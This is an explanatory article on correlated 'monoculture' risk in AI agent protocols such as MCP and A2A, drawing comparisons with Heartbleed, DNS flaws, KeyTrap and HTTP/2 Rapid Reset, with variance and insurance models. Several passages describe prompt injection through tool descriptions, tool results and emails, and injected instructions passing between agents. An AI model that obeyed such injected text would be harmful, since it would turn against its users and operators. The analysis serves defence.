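# Monoculture risk in shared AI agent protocols

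## Agent protocols and the meaning of a software monoculture

Monoculture risk in AI agent protocols is the risk that one flaw appears in many unrelated AI systems at once because they connect to the outside world in the same way. For example, three companies with separate staff and suppliers might build a traveller's AI assistant, a hotel chain's booking agent and a railway company's ticketing agent. If all three agents connect through the same protocol, a mistake in its rules or in a shared code library can expose all three to the same attack at the same time.

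An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with travel planning. A language model alone can write a travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. To do this, the agent needs a connection to each outside service, and developers at first wrote each one by hand. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025) describes the result as the M × N problem. If each of M model providers needs a custom connector to each of N data sources, ten providers and a hundred sources require a thousand connectors.

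An agent protocol removes most of that work. It is a published set of rules for the messages that agents exchange with tools, data sources or other agents. Each side implements the rules once, so 110 implementations (M + N) replace the thousand connectors. The best-known protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The shared rules that save this work also create the monoculture risk. A thousand hand-written connectors would probably contain more mistakes in total than 110 standard implementations, but most of those mistakes would affect only the connector that contained them.

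### One tool call from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in MCP. The host is the AI application, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools or data, such as access to a database. A client is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients. The host keeps the full conversation and sends each server only the part it needs.

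In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The host either starts a weather server as a program on the user's machine or contacts one already running elsewhere, and it creates a client for the connection. The client and server must then establish which protocol version and optional features they both support. They did this in an opening handshake until the revision of 28 July 2026 removed it. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a client can send a separate discovery request to get the server's capabilities in advance. Programs from before and after the change are still in use, so the specification includes a fallback to the handshake.

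The client then requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that formally specifies the inputs it accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers and adds them to the model's context, the text the model works from when it answers. If the weather tool fits the question, the model outputs a call containing the tool's name and the argument "San Francisco".

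The host intercepts the model's call, so the model never contacts the server directly. The host can ask the user for approval or apply a company's policy before the client passes the call on. The server looks up the weather and returns the result, and the host adds it to the conversation so that the model can write its reply. If a server needs more input, such as the user's confirmation before it deletes three files, it returns a request for that input instead of a result. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached.

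Text written by outsiders enters the model's context twice in this sequence, first as tool descriptions and then as tool results. Language models do not reliably distinguish text they should only read from text they should follow. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where a model will read it and wording it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text may be in a document, an email or a tool's output, as Gaire and colleagues note, so the attacker does not need access to the host.

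Servers are also at risk. Many tools accept a web address and fetch whatever is there. If the server does not check where the address leads, an outsider who chooses it can make the server send a request to machines inside its company's network that the outsider could not reach directly. Security engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery (SSRF). An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, links it to prompt injection. The model generates the tool's inputs, so anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the address. On some cloud machines, the forged request can expose access credentials.

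The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes two standard ways to carry the messages, which the specification calls transports. For a local server, the host launches the program on the same machine and exchanges lines of text with it over standard input and output, the channels every program gets from the operating system. For a remote server, the client sends each message over HTTP, as an ordinary web request to a single address. A local server typically serves one client and a remote server many. The messages mean the same on both transports, so a flaw in their meaning affects both local and remote servers, whereas a flaw in the way hosts launch programs affects only local ones. This difference between local and remote servers may shrink, since the Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 includes work to let local servers use the HTTP message format too, which would simplify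 development and give the two kinds of server one more thing in common.

A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google launched in April 2025, adds connections between agents. An agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, follows its progress and receives the result, called an artifact. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, meaning the delegating agent does not learn its model, tools, memory or plan. A company therefore cannot tell through A2A whether a partner's agent depends on the same model or MCP servers as its own. This matters in practice because an agent that accepts work over A2A will commonly call MCP servers to do it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and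 describes how Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, leaving fewer alternatives.

### How widely agents share MCP

Around the end of 2025, Anthropic reported 10,000 active servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), which are code libraries that implement the specification so that developers need not write the message handling themselves. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) put downloads of its main SDKs at close to half a billion a month. In November, Anthropic gave a figure of more than 700 million, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026). More than 2,500 people have contributed to the project since its launch, according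 to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

Download counts don't measure how many systems are deployed. Automated build systems often download the same library again each time they test a change, which inflates the total, while a single download can end up in a product with a million users. Counts of code projects can include many that are empty, inactive or minor. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub in June 2026 and found 148,919 distinct projects related to MCP. They then removed empty and inactive projects, along with those that had fewer than three stars, fewer than three contributors and fewer than 50 recorded changes, which left 33,319, or 22 per cent.

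Public servers are just as hard to count. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 of them on 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official MCP Registry, but had installation figures for only 24,806. A registry listing doesn't show that a server is active, so this total can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 10,000 "active servers".

Tool-call figures measure use more directly. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない*, a Japanese report on a talk by MCP's co-creator, gives a figure of more than 1.2 billion calls a month through Anthropic's Claude models in early 2026. Calls by ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), which does not give the January number. One busy agent can make thousands of calls, so these figures do not show how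 many systems use MCP either. They do show that MCP carries heavy traffic for competing AI companies, which is more useful to an argument about shared flaws than the number of systems.

### Monoculture and the layers at which it arises

In farming, a monoculture is land planted with a single crop, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest. In software, it is a population of systems so alike in one component that a single flaw in it affects most of them. The hotel chain and the railway company may use different models, cloud providers and programming languages and still be part of a monoculture if both run the same faulty library.

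Correlated vulnerabilities can also do harm, even in systems that share no code. A vulnerability is correlated when its presence in one system makes its presence in another more likely. In symbols, P(B | A) > P(B), where A and B stand for the weakness being present in the first and second systems. Developers learning from the same example is enough to cause this.

Gaire and colleagues argue that because MCP standardises access to tools, an attacker can reuse one successful attack pattern against many implementations. They infer this from the protocol's design, and how many implementations are vulnerable to the same attack depends on what they have in common. Agent systems can be alike at five layers.

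The broadest layer is the specification, which sets out what a compliant implementation must, should or may do. It binds every implementation in every language, including those written independently. The development kits are the next layer down. The project gives top-tier status to kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, and the TypeScript and Python kits have each been downloaded more than a billion times. A mistake in a kit passes to the programs built on it, usually without any decision by their developers.

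Coding habits are a separate layer, because developers who use different kits can still make the same mistake. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an examination of 116 official MCP servers by Mastouri and colleagues, in which 92 per cent of the tools did little more than pass calls on to an existing web interface. When so many authors follow one pattern, any check it lacks will be missing from many servers. AI coding assistants may strengthen the effect. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, many developers now build clients and servers by pointing an agent at the project's libraries. If a handful of models write that code, the same coding habits will spread across these clients and servers.

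The same models also run inside the finished agents. The analytics company PostHog publishes data on which models call its own MCP server. In one week, its *MCP leaderboard* attributed 64.8 per cent of the calls to Anthropic's models and 32.1 per cent to OpenAI's. A single model, Claude Opus 5.5, made 45.8 per cent. Most agents report their own model, and the figures cover only one company's traffic, so the shares elsewhere may be quite different. Still, an injected instruction that works on a model in one company's agent has a good chance of working on the same model in another company's agent, whatever protocol connects them.

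Registries and hosting make up the last layer. A registry is a catalogue in which developers and users find servers, and a false or compromised listing can reach everyone who relies on the registry. Despite the length of the catalogue, ten listings account for 65 per cent of the installs that AgentMarketIndex could measure. Hosting firms such as Amazon, Cloudflare and Netlify run MCP servers for many customers, and the start-up Manufact alone hosts thousands. A fault in such a platform can affect all the servers on it, even if they share no code.

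### Specification flaws and implementation flaws

A specification flaw is one that a system has because it follows the rules correctly. MCP's authorisation rules contained a small one until July 2026. To let an agent use a protected service, the user approves access at an authorisation server, which sends the client a one-time code. The client then exchanges the code for an access token. An MCP client may use many services, and therefore many authorisation servers. The earlier rules did not require it to check which server had sent a response, so a dishonest server could trick the client into handing over a code issued by an honest one.

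Engineers call this a mix-up attack. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the revised rules, notes that the attack is more prevalent where one client connects to many servers, as is normal in MCP. The revision requires clients to validate the sender's identity. Authorisation servers *should* supply that identity but do not yet have to, so part of the gap remains.

An implementation flaw is specific to one body of code, and other code that follows the same protocol may not have it. CraftedSignal, a feed of security notices, describes a 2026 case in the mcp-security framework (CVE-2026-45609). The framework fetched URLs needed for login without verifying them, which exposed some installations to server-side request forgery (SSRF). MCP's own documentation describes protections that would have prevented the problem.

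Some flaws lie partly in the specification and partly in the implementation, usually because the specification recommends a safeguard without requiring it. A2A lets a client register an address where an agent sends progress reports. Ghumare notes that the agent *should* refuse to call addresses inside private networks, to prevent request forgery. An agent that omits this check still complies with the protocol.

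Whether a change helps depends on whether the flaw is in an implementation or in the specification. A company can avoid a flaw peculiar to one development kit by switching to another that was written independently, provided the second kit does not contain the same mistake. Switching does not avoid a flaw in the specification, because the more closely the new kit follows the specification, the more faithfully it reproduces the flaw. However, an implementation flaw in a kit that most developers use can affect more systems than a specification flaw in a feature that hardly anyone turns on.

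## What earlier software and protocol monocultures showed

Security engineers argued about software monocultures for two decades before AI agents had shared protocols. The lasting version of the argument appeared in September 2003, when seven specialists published a report on Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on most personal computers. Later flaws in shared libraries and internet standards tested parts of that argument.

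### The argument of 2003

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argues that banks, power companies and governments can no longer work without networked computers, so an attack on the computers is also an attack on the services. Most of those computers run the same operating system, so one flaw in it exposes most of them. A compromised computer can also attack others, and because the others are alike, the same attack keeps working and the damage cascades.

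Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, distinguished two effects of a product's popularity. Attackers prefer a common product because it offers more victims, and infections spread through it faster. A worm that picks targets at random succeeds nine times in ten if 90 per cent of machines run the vulnerable product, and once in ten if 10 per cent do.

In 2003, Geer and colleagues also thought that Microsoft could not patch away the flaws, because it had tied its applications so tightly into Windows that the whole was too complex to secure. The same integration made it expensive for customers to leave. When nobody can remove a risk, they can still spread it, as investors do by holding different assets. But individual buyers have little reason to choose a rarer system, since each gains from using what everyone else uses and bears only a small share of the added risk. Geer and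 colleagues therefore wanted governments to intervene, for instance by limiting any one operating system to less than half of the machines in a critical industry.

Identical machines clearly tend to fail together, but whether mixing operating systems is the right cure depends on its drawbacks and on which attacks it stops. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later had doubts on both counts. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two configured by less expert staff. Schneier also thought two varieties little better than one, since the diversity that protects South American potatoes comes from hundreds of varieties. That seems too strong for a company that can keep operating on half its machines, because a second system helps it a great deal. His point does hold where an attacker needs only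 one way in, since, as he also notes, a network is mostly as secure as its weakest component.

### Which attacks diversity stops

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, computer scientists Birman and Schneider (2009) replied that the usual warning oversimplifies, and that a monoculture should be judged by how attackers will react to it. They had worked through the question after an October 2007 workshop on a US Air Force plan to put virtually the same software on every new desktop machine. The workshop report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), classifies attacks by the origin of the weakness they exploit.

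A configuration attack exploits a mistake by whoever set the machine up, such as a service left open to the internet. A monoculture protects better against these attacks because experts can carefully prepare one configuration and copy it everywhere. If every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly configure one of them wrong.

A technology attack exploits an error by the people who wrote the software. Geer and colleagues worried about this danger, and a monoculture does make it worse. Birman and Schneider propose keeping the common software but using a tool to randomly change each copy, for example its layout in memory, so that an attack built for one copy will probably just crash another.

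A trust attack exploits an assumption about which machines can rely on each other. Computers inside an organisation's network often accept requests from one another that they would refuse from outside, so an attacker who gets into any one of them can use it to reach the rest. Software diversity makes this worse, because machines with different weaknesses give the attacker more ways to get in.

Birman and Schneider's advice follows from the order in which attackers are likely to act. Attackers will use configuration mistakes for as long as they can find them, because those are the easiest to exploit. A monoculture removes many of these mistakes, so attackers turn to errors in the software, and the random changes then weaken some of those attacks. The advice holds only if configuration mistakes were the main problem to begin with. Schneider reports a belief that they were, but concedes that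 researchers outside classified work had no good figures on how common each kind of attack was.

The workshop report also describes standards as a form of monoculture, because every product that follows a standard has the same interface. If the flaw is in the behavior the interface specifies, using different code to implement it gives no protection. Four internet flaws show how far this is true in practice.

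### A flaw in one library

Heartbleed, which became public on 7 April 2014, was a bug in OpenSSL, a free code library that many programs use to encrypt connections under the TLS protocol. TLS has an optional heartbeat feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one, so anyone who overstated it received up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which could include passwords and the server's private encryption keys.

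Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable when the bug was disclosed. The researchers could only estimate a range because many sites had patched before their first scan two days later. For the upper bound, they found that 60 per cent of encrypted sites supported heartbeats and that 91 per cent of those ran web-server software known to be vulnerable, which gives 55 per cent. For the lower bound, they relied on OpenSSL having added heartbeats in the same release as two newer versions of TLS. Before disclosure, about 33 per cent of encrypted sites supported those versions, and 73 per cent of those ran vulnerable server software, which gives 24 per cent.

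Codenomicon, a security firm that found the flaw independently of Google, guessed a higher figure, 66 per cent, from the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, the two main web servers that use OpenSSL. But some operators had older versions of the library without the heartbeat feature, and others may have turned it off. Netcraft, an internet research firm, found heartbeats enabled on only 17.5 per cent of the encrypted sites in its survey, probably because it looked well beyond the most popular ones.

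Systems built on other libraries were not affected, because GnuTLS, NSS, Bouncy Castle and several others either discarded the malformed message or did not support heartbeats. Microsoft's web server was also safe, except at a few sites where a separate vulnerable product handled the encryption in front of it. But OpenSSL was also used in places where few owners would have thought to look. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of vulnerable device and software package, including printers, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops.

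OpenSSL released a corrected version on the day of disclosure. After 22 hours only five of the hundred most popular sites were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours none were. Smaller sites took longer. Of the encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5 per cent were vulnerable two days after disclosure and 3.1 per cent on 4 June, with most of the decline in the first two weeks. When the researchers wrote to operators who had not yet patched, patching among them rose by 47 per cent.

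If an attacker had already copied a server's private key, installing the new version was not enough. The operator also needed a new key and a new certificate, the document that ties the key to the site. Only 10 per cent of the popular sites that were vulnerable two days after disclosure replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 per cent of those that did kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

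### A protocol flaw that some software avoided

In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the design of the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. A server called a resolver looks up names for users and stores each answer temporarily in a cache. In cache poisoning, an attacker sends the resolver a forged answer before the genuine one arrives. The resolver stores the forgery and directs everyone who asks for that name to the wrong machine.

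To get a forged answer accepted, the attacker must guess a random number that the resolver attached to its query. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, explains that this number has only 16 bits. It therefore has 65,536 possible values, and an attacker needs 32,768 guesses on average. Attackers previously had few chances to guess, because a resolver that had stored the genuine answer stopped sending queries until the entry expired, but Kaminsky found a way to make it keep sending them.

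A resolver can make guessing much harder by also sending each query from a randomly chosen port, one of about 65,000 numbered channels on the machine, because the attacker then has to guess the port too. If every port were available, the average number of guesses would rise from 32,768 to about two billion (2³¹). Some ports are reserved, so the real figure is lower. The maker of MaraDNS told CERT/CC that its software used 12 random bits for the port, which means an average of about 134 million guesses.

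MaraDNS was one of several products largely protected from the flaw because their developers had already taken this precaution. PowerDNS had randomised its ports since April 2006 and also dropped a query when a run of near misses suggested an attack. Unbound and OpenDNS used random ports too. Far more products were vulnerable, including BIND, a widely used free DNS program, products from FreeBSD, IBM, F5 Networks and others that contained BIND, and software from Microsoft and Cisco. Lendl and Kaplan (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, wrote that the flaw affected "almost all DNS servers".

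The standard allowed both fixed and random ports, so the careful and the careless developers had all followed it. Independently written software was therefore more useful here than Schneider's point about faulty interfaces would suggest. But it gave only partial protection. The makers of Unbound said that DNS was "inherently vulnerable" to such attacks whatever an implementer did, and *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), from ISC, the organisation behind BIND, describes digital signatures on DNS answers as the only full solution.

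According to DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, the repair began in secret when experts met at Microsoft's offices on 31 March 2008, and almost all vendors released patches together on 8 July. They had hoped to keep the details quiet until August, but they leaked on 21 July. By then, about half of the traffic that Lendl and Kaplan measured at an Austrian DNS server came from random ports, according to Slashdot's *Patch DNS Servers Faster*. Large internet providers had patched immediately, but progress then slowed sharply. A patched resolver could still be exposed if it sat behind a router that replaced its random ports with predictable ones.

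### Flaws in following the standard

The signatures that ISC recommended belong to DNSSEC, an extension that lets a resolver reject forged answers. But resolvers that used it turned out to have a flaw of their own, called KeyTrap. Each signature carries a short tag that identifies the key needed to check it. If several keys have the same tag, the standard requires the resolver to try each one until one works. A later document strongly recommends that it try every signature too. Both measures were meant to keep sites reachable when some of their keys were faulty or out of date.

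An attacker can exploit this tolerance to make a resolver do an enormous amount of work, because the number of checks is the number of keys multiplied by the number of signatures. In *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024) built a single DNS response with 582 keys that shared a tag and 340 signatures, none of them valid. The resulting 197,880 checks take about three minutes at just under a millisecond each, and the resolver answers no other queries during that time.

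The researchers found every DNSSEC-validating program and service in their sample vulnerable, including PowerDNS and Unbound, whose random ports had helped protect them in 2008. One response stalled PowerDNS for 170 seconds and Unbound for 1,014, because Unbound by default retried five times after a failure. BIND stalled for more than 16 hours because it chose the next key inefficiently. Knot stalled for less than a minute because it had room for only 126 keys, a limit its developers regarded as a bug and later removed. Differences between the programs therefore changed the length of the stall by a factor of about a thousand, but none of them prevented it.

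Resolvers that did not check DNSSEC signatures were safe from KeyTrap but had less protection against forgery. Heftrig and colleagues cite measurements showing that in December 2023 about 31 per cent of web users worldwide relied on resolvers that did check them. The requirement to try all keys dates from 1999, and BIND had contained the vulnerable code since 2000. Experts had discussed colliding tags as a possible weakness, but vendors did nothing until someone demonstrated a practical attack.

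Repair took about three months and several failed attempts. The researchers told a closed group of 31 vendors, operators and standards experts about the flaw on 2 November 2023. Akamai first limited the number of failed checks per lookup, and the researchers got round this by spreading the work over many lookups. BIND's developers then allowed no failures at all, but the researchers overloaded the software with a calculation the limit did not cover. Akamai's next version restricted the number of keys with the same tag, but large numbers of valid signatures still overloaded it. The first patch to withstand every variant also capped total checks for the type of request that had let those signatures through. Vendors scheduled their releases for late January and early February 2024.

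All of these patches break the DNSSEC standard in some respect. The developers could accept this because honest sites rarely need what the standard requires. Among the million most popular domains, the researchers found only two with colliding keys, and neither had more than two of them, so a limit of four does no harm. The patches reduced the problem but did not remove it. In a patched copy of Unbound, one hostile request could still use as much capacity as eight ordinary ones.

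Heftrig and colleagues ran all their tests on isolated machines, so KeyTrap is evidence of a shared vulnerability but not of an actual mass attack. HTTP/2 Rapid Reset was such an attack. HTTP/2 is a version of the web's basic protocol that lets a browser make many requests over one connection and cancel any it no longer needs. Cisco Talos, a security research group, traces the flaw to the way the protocol handles cancellation. A server limits how many requests a client can have open at once, but a cancelled request frees its place immediately, so the client can keep opening and cancelling requests while the server does work for each one.

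Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare noticed such attacks in late August 2023. The Hacker News' *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) reports peaks of 398 million requests a second against Google, 201 million against Cloudflare and 155 million against AWS. eSecurity Planet's *‘Rapid Reset’ DDoS Attack Hits HTTP/2 Web Servers* reports that attackers did this with a network of only 20,000 machines, and that the entire web typically handled one to three billion requests a second at the time.

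Cloudflare said it believed that any vendor that had implemented HTTP/2, including "every modern web server", would be subject to the Rapid Reset attack. It inferred this from the protocol's design rather than from a count of vulnerable servers, so the attack's reach is less certain than Heartbleed's. The newer HTTP/3 does not have the flaw, and InfoQ (2023) points to an explanation by Robin Marx, a protocol expert at Akamai. Under HTTP/3, a server grants its clients a running allowance of new requests, so cancelling one does not automatically make room for another.

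The three companies had defences in place when they disclosed the flaw on 10 October, about six weeks after they first saw the attacks. Other operators had to wait for a patch from their web server's maker or change the server's settings, as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised in its alert *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Vulnerability, CVE-2023-44487* (2023).

### How far the comparison with agents holds

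Heartbleed is the closest match for a flaw in an MCP development kit, because a kit sits inside other products just as OpenSSL does. A company that buys an agent may know little about the kit inside it, just as a shop may have known little about the encryption in its till. Download figures are a poor guide to exposure, as the market shares of Apache and Nginx were, because exposure depends on which version a product contains and whether the faulty feature is on.

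The two DNS cases suggest that independently written software protects users from a flaw in a specification mainly when the specification allows a safe choice. In 2008 it did, and users of independently written software benefited from developers who had done more than the standard required. With KeyTrap, the standard required the dangerous behaviour, and independent code mostly affected how long the outage lasted. The mix-up flaw in MCP's authorisation rules resembles the 2008 case because the old rules allowed developers to add the missing check wherever the server supplied its identity.

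Coordinating a repair may be harder than it was for DNS, where 31 participants could represent most of the important software. MCP has only a few main development kits but tens of thousands of active projects around them, and no small group can fix a flaw in the projects' own code.

Trust attacks carry over to agent protocols almost unchanged. Because one model reads the text from all of an MCP host's servers, a single hostile server can influence what the model does with the others. Building each server with a different development kit would not help, and might give an attacker more weak points to choose from.

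None of the four internet flaws spread from machine to machine by itself, so they provide little evidence about the cascade that Geer and colleagues feared. Agents might be more prone to such a cascade. When one agent sends another its results over A2A, the receiving agent may act on an instruction hidden in them and pass it on.

The comparison is weakest for the language model. An engineer could describe each of the four flaws exactly (a false length, a predictable port, too many keys, too many cancellations) and write a check for it. In a prompt injection, the protocol correctly delivers a well-formed message, and the harm comes from how the model interprets it. The shared component is then a model that uses the same text as both information and instructions.

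Web browsers are a closer precedent, since they run scripts that arrive with a page. Schneider's report called standards that support downloaded code "particularly worrisome" and noted that the random changes it recommended did not work for interpreted languages. A script does not depend on the interpreter's memory layout, so randomizing that layout does not affect it. But a browser can identify scripts from a page's markup, while a language model has little to go on except the meaning of the text.

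This makes the shared weakness both broader and less predictable than in the earlier cases. An exploit for OpenSSL did not work against GnuTLS, but an attacker can try the same English instruction on models from every major developer. The exploit worked every time on a vulnerable copy of OpenSSL, whereas models differ in how readily they follow an injected instruction, and the same model may follow it in one conversation but not in the next.

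A developer that hosts its own model can fix it for all customers at once, which no one could do for the printers and tills that contained OpenSSL, but it is much harder to know whether the fix has worked. Resolver makers could set a limit of four colliding keys because legitimate sites never came close to that number. No comparable limit exists for text. A legitimate email may well contain a request to forward a file to the accounts department, and a host that blocked every message containing a request would block much of the work that people want agents to do.

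## How sharing turns separate failures into simultaneous ones

Suppose 1,000 companies each run one AI agent, and attackers have a 1 per cent chance of compromising any given agent in a year. On average they will compromise ten agents a year, whether the agents have nothing in common or all run identical code. Sharing changes how the failures cluster. If the agents are unrelated, attackers will compromise between four and sixteen of them in about 96 years out of 100. If the agents are identical in every way that matters to an attacker, there will be no failures in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 agents will fail in the remaining year.

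### The variance formula

Let N be the number of systems and p the chance that attackers compromise a given system in a year. If each system scores 1 when they compromise it and 0 otherwise, the scores add up to the number of compromised systems. Each score averages p, so the total averages Np. Averages add this way even when the scores are related, so sharing does not change the mean.

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, does depend on sharing. A single score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the sum contains N of these terms, plus a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of systems. The covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together, and here it equals r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between the two. Adding everything up gives:

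Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

At r = 0 the systems fail independently, and at r = 1 either all of them fail or none do. Because the formula multiplies r by N − 1, even a weak correlation has a large effect in a large population. With 1,000 systems and r = 0.1, the bracket comes to 100.9, so the variance is about 100 times what it would be without correlation, and the standard deviation about 10 times.

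| Correlation (r) | Average number compromised | Standard deviation | Chance that two given systems both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 1 in 917 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 |

The last column is calculated from the chance that a second agent fails if the first has failed, which is p + r(1 − p). With p = 1 per cent and r = 0.1, if one agent has failed, the chance that any other fails rises from 1 per cent to 10.9 per cent.

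The table holds p fixed, but sharing could raise or lower it. A popular development kit attracts more attackers, though it also gets more reviewers and probably faster patches.

Two populations of 1,000 agents can also have the same mean and standard deviation but very different worst years. Suppose both average 10 failures a year, with a correlation of about 0.1 between agents' failures. In the first, a shared flaw has about a one in a thousand chance each year of bringing down all the agents, and in every other year about nine fail independently. In the second, the probability of failure varies from year to year for all the agents together. If it follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain probability, about 65 per cent of years have no failures and about one in 40 has more than 100, but all 1,000 agents practically never fail at once.

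The second pattern is called the beta-binomial model. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) compared it with another model when estimating correlation from a honeynet, a network of decoy machines that records attacks. Böhme and Kataria regarded their results as rough, but earlier evidence for correlated cyber risk was mostly anecdotal.

### Who bears the risk

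An insurer must hold much more money in reserve when failures are correlated. If it covers all 1,000 agents and each claim costs $1 million, it pays $10 million in an average year. With independent failures, a $20 million reserve is enough in almost every year. With perfectly correlated failures, the average is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve and must charge customers for the cost of keeping that money available.

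Insurers normally reduce such swings by selling more policies, but this works less well when failures are correlated. If failures are independent, growing from 100 customers to a million cuts the standard deviation from 1 per cent of customers to 0.01 per cent. With a correlation of r = 0.1, the same growth cuts it only from 3.3 to 3.1 per cent.

Böhme and Kataria distinguish the correlation of failures within one firm from the correlation between firms. The first affects whether a firm seeks insurance, and the second affects the premium. An attack by a dishonest employee can damage many of a firm's systems at once but is unlikely to coincide with similar attacks elsewhere, so an insurer can pool that risk. Damage from a worm that spreads through a common operating system is correlated at both levels. Damage from a flaw in an MCP development kit would be too, if a company builds all its agents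 on the same kit as everyone else.

That combination is bad for the insurance market because the firms with the most reason to want cover are the most expensive to insure together. It also weakens one hope for cyber-insurance, that lower premiums would reward firms for better security. *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), a companion paper by the same two researchers, studies when the two levels of correlation allow a market to exist.

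*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) calls a risk systematic when several firms share a vulnerability, for example because they use the same software, and systemic when a failure spreads from one firm to another. A flawed kit is a systematic risk, while an instruction that passes from agent to agent over A2A is a systemic one. The variance formula accounts for both through r, but contagion also raises p, because an agent can fail through another agent's weakness as well as its own.

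Regulators have a similar interest to insurers because they care whether the public can still get a service. If ten booking agents out of 1,000 fail, travellers can use the other 990, but if all 1,000 fail on the same day, travellers have no alternative, even if the average number of failures over a century is the same.

The problem also affects a single system and its backup. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and they fail independently, the chance that both fail that year is 1 in 10,000. If their failures have a correlation of r = 0.1, that chance is about eleven times as high. At r = 1, the backup adds no protection because it always fails when the main system does.

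MCP tools that can replace one another may still fail together if they depend on the same service. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, sorted the tools on public MCP servers by function and found that 98.5 per cent had at least one alternative. For example, eighteen tools send email through Gmail, from servers written in Python, Go, TypeScript and C#. An agent that loses one of them has seventeen others, but all eighteen depend on Gmail, and some are likely to share a development kit as well.

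A single firm has little reason to pay extra to be different from its competitors, as Geer and colleagues argued about operating systems. If it runs one agent, its chance of a break-in is p, whatever happens to its competitors.

When one firm runs many systems, failures that arrive together take longer to repair. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated failures, diversification, and information security risk management*, modelled this as a queue in which broken machines wait for a limited repair staff. Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents and can repair ten a day. Ten failures scattered over a year cause at most about ten agent-days of lost service. If all 1,000 agents fail together once a century, the last one waits 100 days and the average wait is about 50. The firm then loses roughly 50,000 agent-days, or an average of 500 a year. Both cases average ten failures a year, but the firm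 loses about 50 times as much service when the failures coincide.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a firm that considers the benefits of compatible software but ignores correlated failure will make its systems too uniform. They also find that mixing software is worthwhile only under certain conditions, because variety has drawbacks too.

### The concentration index

To apply any of this to MCP, one needs to know how much its users have in common. A simple measure starts by dividing the systems into families, such as all the servers written in one language. If a flaw affects a whole family, it exposes a fraction of the population equal to that family's share. If the chance that a flaw falls on a family also equals its share, the expected fraction exposed is the sum of the squared shares:

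H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

With two families at 60 and 40 per cent, H is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. The reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized families that would give the same H, here about 1.9.

The index depends heavily on the assumption that flaws are more likely in more popular families. This is reasonable for flaws that people find by looking for them, since attackers and researchers tend to examine common software. If flaws were equally likely in every family, the expected exposure would be one divided by the number of families. If attackers always targeted the largest family, the expected exposure would be that family's share.

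H is also the chance that two systems picked at random belong to the same family. Someone who chose a main server and a backup without checking how either was built would therefore get two from the same family with probability H. If members of a family always failed together and different families failed independently, the average correlation r between two systems in a large population would be almost exactly H.

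### What systems built on MCP have in common

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected server listings from six online catalogues in the summer of 2025. It discarded just over half as empty, abandoned or unchanged copies of other projects, leaving 8,060 servers. Of these, 55.0 per cent were written in JavaScript, 38.3 per cent in Python, 4.1 per cent in Go, 1.6 per cent in Java and 0.9 per cent in Rust.

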